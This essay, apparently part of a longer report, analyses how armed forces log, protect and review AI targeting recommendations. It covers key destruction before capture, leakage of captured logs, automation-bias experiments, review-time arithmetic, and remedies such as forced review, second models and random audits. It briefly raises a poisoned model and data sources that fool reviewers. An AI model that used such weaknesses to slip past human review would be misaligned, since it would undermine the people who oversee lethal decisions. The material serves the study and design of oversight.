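If the computer encrypts everything it stores, the crew can make the data useless to an opponent by destroying the encryption key. Overwriting a 1-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes. Destroying the 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second and is just as effective, provided the opponent can't get another copy.

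A wipe doesn't have to destroy the log's structure. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents that erases the sensitive contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions. The hash chain remains valid, and the system logs the erasure. It does this for privacy, on computers that aren't at risk of capture. If a vehicle had sent the same short entries to its headquarters, investigators would still know that a commander approved a strike at 10:07, but not what was on his screen.

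The force can save more of its records if either of two keys can open each one, with one key kept in the vehicle and the other at headquarters. The crew destroys the vehicle's key before abandoning it. The opponent then can't read the disk, but headquarters can if troops recover the vehicle. However, an opponent who keeps the disk and later steals the headquarters key could read everything. For records that name informants, a force may reasonably choose not to keep a key at headquarters, so that no one can read them after the crew destroys the vehicle's key.

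An officer could also claim a risk of capture to get rid of embarrassing evidence. Before it destroys the key, the computer should therefore send a short signed message with the time, the reason and the number of the last entry. If the last witnessed root covered 4,790 entries and this message gives 4,812 as the last entry, investigators know that the final 22 entries had no witness. They can compare the stated reason with the vehicle's position and other units' reports. These checks don't prove the officer's motive, but they make a false claim riskier.

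If the link is completely jammed, even the short message won't get through. The crew should still wipe the device, because waiting for a connection could give the opponent the names of people he can arrest or kill. To limit the loss of records, the force has to copy the most important ones to another vehicle beforehand, whenever the two are in range.

### What a captured log reveals

Good provenance makes a log more dangerous if an opponent obtains it. A list of sources can show the opponent which of their radios the force can intercept, which buildings it watches and who has been talking to it. The opponent could use the list to find and remove those sources, or to feed false reports through the ones the staff trust most.

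Intruders can steal a log without capturing any equipment. NIST's *CVE-2025-68609 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a fault in a Palantir service called Aries that let people view and manage system logs without a password in some installations with default settings. The entry doesn't connect the fault with NGC2 or any other military system, but it shows that the software that handles logs needs as much protection as the AI-DSS.

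Replacing secret names with hashes gives them limited protection. If an entry contains only the hash of an informant's name, an opponent with a list of a million local names can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each name before hashing it and storing that number elsewhere. The roots that go to witnesses need the same precaution, since an opponent might otherwise use them to test guesses about the contents of a short log.

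Encryption can also limit what investigators see. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that encrypts each event with its own key, so an investigator who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. But the software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who gets the batch key can read all its events. A vehicle should hold batch keys only for its recent records, and never the master key that the software derives them from.

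Even a fully encrypted log reveals when entries arrived and how large they were. If a headquarters normally records 200 events an hour and suddenly records 2,000, an opponent who can see the traffic may guess that it is preparing an attack. The computer can hide the increase by sending a root of the same size at the same interval whether or not anything has happened, but it then has to transmit even when silence would be safer.

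## Whether people can check recommendations in time

Even a complete, well-protected log can't prevent a mistaken strike unless someone reads the relevant part before the launch. Operators, supervisors and investigators need different things from the trace. An operator checks a single recommendation within seconds or minutes, a supervisor looks for problems across many recommendations while the operation continues, and an investigator reconstructs one decision weeks or years later.

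| Who checks | Question | What the trace has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is this recommendation right? | The date of the oldest observation, the number of independent origins, any contrary report, the image itself |
| Supervisor | Do the staff or the software keep making the same mistake? | Approval times, rejection rates, the age of the sources, the results of spot checks |
| Investigator | What happened, and why? | The full inputs, the model version, all search results, what the screen showed, who approved |

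One document can't serve all three. A 200-kilobyte record contains about 33,000 words of plain text, which would take an operator more than two hours to read at 240 words a minute. Even a 5-kilobyte list of sources would take three and a half minutes. The software therefore has to prepare a summary of a few lines, and its designers decide what to leave out. An investigator needs the rest, because the cause of an error may be something the operator never saw.

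*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) discusses reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. When asked about them, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. By contrast, after a US drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. An article in War on the Rocks points out that armed forces use such reviews to improve their targeting, and that they would lose this ability if nobody could trace how AI chose targets.

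### Approval and control

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, as quoted by Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Written out in full, the argument that human approval secures control looks like this:

1. A person approves every strike.
2. That person can see the grounds for the recommendation.
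3. That person has time to examine them.
4. That person can refuse.
5. Therefore, that person controls the outcome.

The US military says a commander always makes the final decision, and public accounts of the Iran war generally support this. But the commander reviews only the options the software displays. If it ranks 400 buildings and displays the top 50, nobody has decided what to do about the other 350. War on the Rocks calls this problem the "triage trap".

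Control can also lie with whoever sets the confidence threshold. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants, described operators who had only seconds to decide on each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that this account is probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any operator looked at a name, and an audit of individual approvals would miss it.

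The claim that the person can see the grounds for a recommendation is weaker. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises an interview with the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who described an Army artillery targeter. He was sceptical of the software at first but came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little information about why the machine had flagged each target. His experience, reported at second hand, shows that a trained soldier can give a valid approval without knowing the grounds, though not how common this is.

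Officers can always formally refuse a recommendation, but refusing may take more effort than approving. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, an officer with 200 items left will be tempted to approve. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people usually blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, which should make refusal feel safer. A campaign that counts targets hit can reverse this, because officers then have to explain rejecting many targets but not approving many.

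There are no public figures for how often Maven's users reject a target. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them.

A person who sees the grounds for a recommendation, has time to check it and can refuse it still does not control the outcome unless she can also recognise when it is wrong. Of these conditions, the last is the one psychologists can test.

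### Five thousand targets a day

According to Manson, the Maven Smart System now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterward. GZERO Media paraphrases her as saying that the ability to verify or cross-check targets is "quietly eroding" at this pace.

Suppose 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day without a break. Together they have 720,000 seconds a day, or 144 seconds for each of 5,000 targets. In that time a person can read about 580 words, or glance at an image and two short reports. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the targets are wrong and that reviewers catch 30 per cent of those. They would then catch 30 of the 100 wrong targets and miss the other 70. The number of reviewers, the error rate and the catch rate are assumptions, because the Pentagon has published none of them.

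With 1,000 targets, the same staff would have 12 minutes for each. Twenty of the targets would be wrong, and if the longer check caught 60 per cent of them, only 8 would pass. With five times as many targets, the staff would then miss almost nine times as many errors.

Having two people check every target does not necessarily help, because each would have half the time, 72 seconds. If each still caught 30 per cent of errors, independently, 49 errors would pass instead of 70. But if halving the time also halved each person's catch rate, 72 would pass, slightly more than with one checker.

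Reviewers also reject correct targets. If they reject 5 per cent of the 4,900 correct ones, they will make 245 mistaken rejections, alongside the 30 justified ones. A commander who examines the rejections will find that almost nine in ten were mistaken, and may tell staff to trust the software more.

The figure of 5,000 describes how many targets the system can process, but US forces struck only about 13,000 in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. If Maven had run at full capacity, most of its output could not have led to a strike. Twenty reviewers who checked only those 340 targets would have 35 minutes for each, enough to open the images and ask a colleague. Whether they get that long depends on where in the process the careful review happens, which the public accounts don't make clear.

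War on the Rocks gives a much shorter time, about 86 seconds per decision, which it gets by dividing 24 hours by the 1,000 strikes of the war's first day. This figure is a fair measure of the tempo but a poor estimate of how long anyone looked at a given building, because planners had several days before the war and many people worked in parallel.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly attributes the accidents to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, can be worse. Kahn and colleagues write that the combat system of the USS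 Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They answered, usually received advice from a supposed AI program or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

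In the researchers' statistical model, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more dependent on the software if it gives them confidence without showing them how it fails.

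In practice, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little basis for rejecting bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the advice against the picture.

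| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer, out of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to a wrong answer when the AI advice was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, practice score and views of AI) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. This encouraging result weakens the common assumption that soldiers will obey a computer. But the experiment does not show that military training caused the difference, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim it does. The cadets differed from the public in many ways and took the survey three years later, and only 45 per cent of those invited completed it.

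Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when they read that testing was still under way. The description did not predict accuracy in the experiment, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, although Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as well-founded trust. An operator might likewise rely on a model because it was approved, even if somebody had poisoned it before the tests.

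The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That number probably overstates their distrust. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so 229 rejections in 516 trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of it. More likely, the count includes cadets whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues caution that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

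Errors were probably easier to catch in the experiment than in work with an AI-DSS, because participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas Maven's users see a box on the map first. Participants also got bad advice about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so good software can make its rare errors harder to notice.

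People are also more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When 1 picture in 100 contained one, they missed 30 per cent. An operator who has approved 300 correct targets in a row is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a tool.

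The West Point study also tested only whether people follow a wrong alert, so it could not measure what they do when the software misses something and gives no alert.

### Explanations, scores and sources

Developers often propose having the software explain its recommendations to solve this problem. The best experiments used civilians, and their results are mixed. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people solve tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right, and did not improve the joint results. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that people can use a score to decide when to doubt the model, but not to find a better answer.

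Links to sources look more promising. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations again increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong ones when the model also provided sources.

Effort may explain the difference. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than doing the task alone. An operator would need as long to verify "The building has the features of a depot" as to answer the original question, but could check "The only report of ammunition dates from June 2017" in a few seconds if it linked to the report. A trace helps the operator to the extent that it contains statements that can be checked quickly, though even then a written explanation may not describe how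 the model reached its score.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested a more forceful approach with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, and others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a military that chooses software by user preference may choose the wrong version. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, is consistent with these results. It concludes that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

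These experiments are better evidence about which design works best than about how many errors an operator would catch in a war, because none of them put people under fire or kept them at a screen for ten hours.

### The case for speed

Slow review can harm people too. If a rocket launcher will fire on a town in 15 minutes and the staff need 20 to approve a strike on the launcher, the approval comes too late to protect the town. A commander who decides more slowly than the opponent also has to react to a situation that has already changed.

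The manual method was not especially careful, either. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that before Project Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. He described the resulting fatigue as a serious drawback. A tired analyst in the fifteenth hour will miss things that a vision model would flag, including children near a target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group ARI, calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting but grants that there is a serious case for military AI because it handles information at a scale and speed that no human team can match.

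AI can also check targets as well as propose them. War on the Rocks suggests a "live red team", a program that continuously tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria and flags possible problems to the commander. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a research programme that the US intelligence community already funds, which aims to challenge intelligence analysts' conclusions so that they can improve their arguments. An AI checker does not get tired, and it can examine every target instead of a sample.

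The harm done by a delay depends on the target. If targets move at the rates in the earlier example of week-old data, waiting a day wastes a fifth of the strikes on artillery batteries but only 1 per cent of those on depots. The argument for speed is therefore strong for mobile weapons and usually weak for buildings. The start of a war is a partial exception, because an opponent under attack will empty its depots and barracks within hours. Even then, the force has often had months to check those buildings beforehand.

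### The case against it

Critics object that the time AI saves is used for more targets rather than better checks. The software removes the slow steps during which somebody might have noticed a mistake, and although a person's approval is still officially required, that person does less and less. Hehir adds that such systems can produce more data than people can process, and that errors can pass undetected from one stage to the next.

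Whether people can check AI recommendations in time was the main theme of a hearing on 16 September 2026 held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives that cannot advance legislation itself. The hearing's page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), specifically names decision support systems and mentions growing concern about the loss of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control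 of AI-enabled decisions.

Several of the witnesses' organisations have studied the subject for years. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) mentions more than a decade of research on what happens when people lose meaningful control over the use of force, as well as work on Israel's automated tools. No one from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so the hearing was a better source for the critics' concerns than for evidence about how Maven's users work.

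Former military lawyers have similar worries. Gary Corn, once a deputy legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compares the military's approach to sprinting with scissors, according to Lyngaas. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

Another objection is that checking the data cannot settle every judgement. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical enemy commander whose compound is a lawful target, but who is also in secret talks about a ceasefire. He is about to leave, and a strike would almost certainly end the talks. The strike could be a serious mistake even if every item in the database were correct. A reviewer with 144 seconds will probably check the coordinates and not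 get as far as considering whether the strike is wise.

The critics' argument about time is stronger than their argument about psychology, because 144 seconds can be too short even for an unbiased reviewer. The claim that soldiers defer blindly to machines rests mostly on civilian experiments and individual accounts, and the West Point results count against its stronger versions. Critics also tend to compare AI with an ideal of careful human review that armed forces have not always met. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* describes reporting on strikes in Syria in 2017 and 2018 in which US forces routinely bypassed their own disciplined targeting process, years before Maven used language models.

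But this history does little to help the case for speed. If people bypassed a process that took hours, they have more reason to bypass one that has to keep up with 5,000 targets a day. War on the Rocks draws the most useful conclusion from the dispute, which is that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at this pace and have to redesign it.

### Comparing the remedies

The following table applies several remedies to the example of 5,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The staff have 720,000 seconds in every case, not counting the random re-checks, which a separate team does. All the catch rates are assumptions, chosen to show how each remedy works.

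| Remedy | Assumptions | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reviewers catch 30% | 70 |
| Training | Reviewers catch 45% | 55 |
| Random re-checks | Another team studies 100 approved targets in depth | About 69 |
| Forced review of old or single-source data | 750 targets get ten minutes each | 52 |
| Second model with its own data | It flags 60 of the errors and 5% of the good targets | 42 |
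| Second model with the same data | It flags 10 of the errors and 5% of the good targets | About 70 |
| Limit of 2,000 targets a day | Reviewers catch half of 40 errors | 20 |

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce. CSET recommends thorough training for all operators, examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of whole units. It also recommends that each unit have an officer who records the system's flaws and users' mistakes. However, an operator trained to check how old a report is can't do so if the screen doesn't show the date.

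Random re-checks stop very few errors, because the team sees only 100 of nearly 5,000 approved targets. They are useful because they show the supervisor how many errors are getting through. On these assumptions, the team has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one error on a given day and should find about ten in a week. A sudden rise in the errors found could be the first sign of a poisoned data source.

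Supervisors can measure reviewers' performance in a similar way by planting known errors among the real targets, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 9 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate of 30 per cent is measured rather than assumed. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which should keep reviewers more alert. The software must prevent any planted target from reaching a weapon. A simpler check uses only the log to calculate the average time spent on each target. An operator who approved 60 targets in ten minutes spent an average of ten seconds on each.

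Forced review gives more time to the targets most likely to be wrong. Suppose 750 of the 5,000 targets depend on a single origin or on observations more than a year old, and that these include 60 of the 100 errors. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each and catch 42 of the 60. They have only about a minute for each of the other 4,250 targets, where they catch 6 of the 40 errors. In total they catch 48 errors instead of 30, with no additional staff. To select targets for this review, the software needs a record of the date and origin of every claim. An opponent can get around the review by planting several fresh reports. Commanders must also be unable to skip it. Similar warnings were reportedly given before the Minab strike, but commanders could dismiss them. The software could refuse to forward such a target until a named person has recorded a new check.

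Among the remedies that still process all 5,000 targets, a second model lets the fewest errors pass if it has its own sources, such as public maps or new satellite images. It flags 305 targets, and reviewers spend ten minutes on each. They stop 48 of the 60 errors it flags and 10 of the 40 it misses. A second model that reads the same database as the first will repeat most of its mistakes. Staff then spend over 40 hours in total on flags that are nearly all false, and about as many errors pass as with no remedy. Buyers should therefore ask where a checking program gets its data before they ask which model it uses.

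A daily limit lets the fewest wrong targets through, but mostly because the staff handle fewer targets. At the original error rate, 28 wrong targets would have passed among 2,000, so the extra time for each check accounts for only 8 of the 50 errors avoided. The other 42 were among the 3,000 targets that nobody processed that day, which also included real launchers. It makes more sense to limit the rate for buildings and other fixed targets and leave a faster route open for mobile weapons. CSET similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which people may use an AI-DSS.

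Investigators can strengthen all of these rules by auditing strikes afterwards. Lawfare proposed such audits to deter officers from getting around the targeting process, and they could start without a complaint. If investigators audited a random 5 per cent of strikes, an officer who skipped a required check on 20 strikes would have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one of them audited. At 340 strikes a day, investigators would have to carry out 17 audits a day, which is feasible only if the records are already in order.
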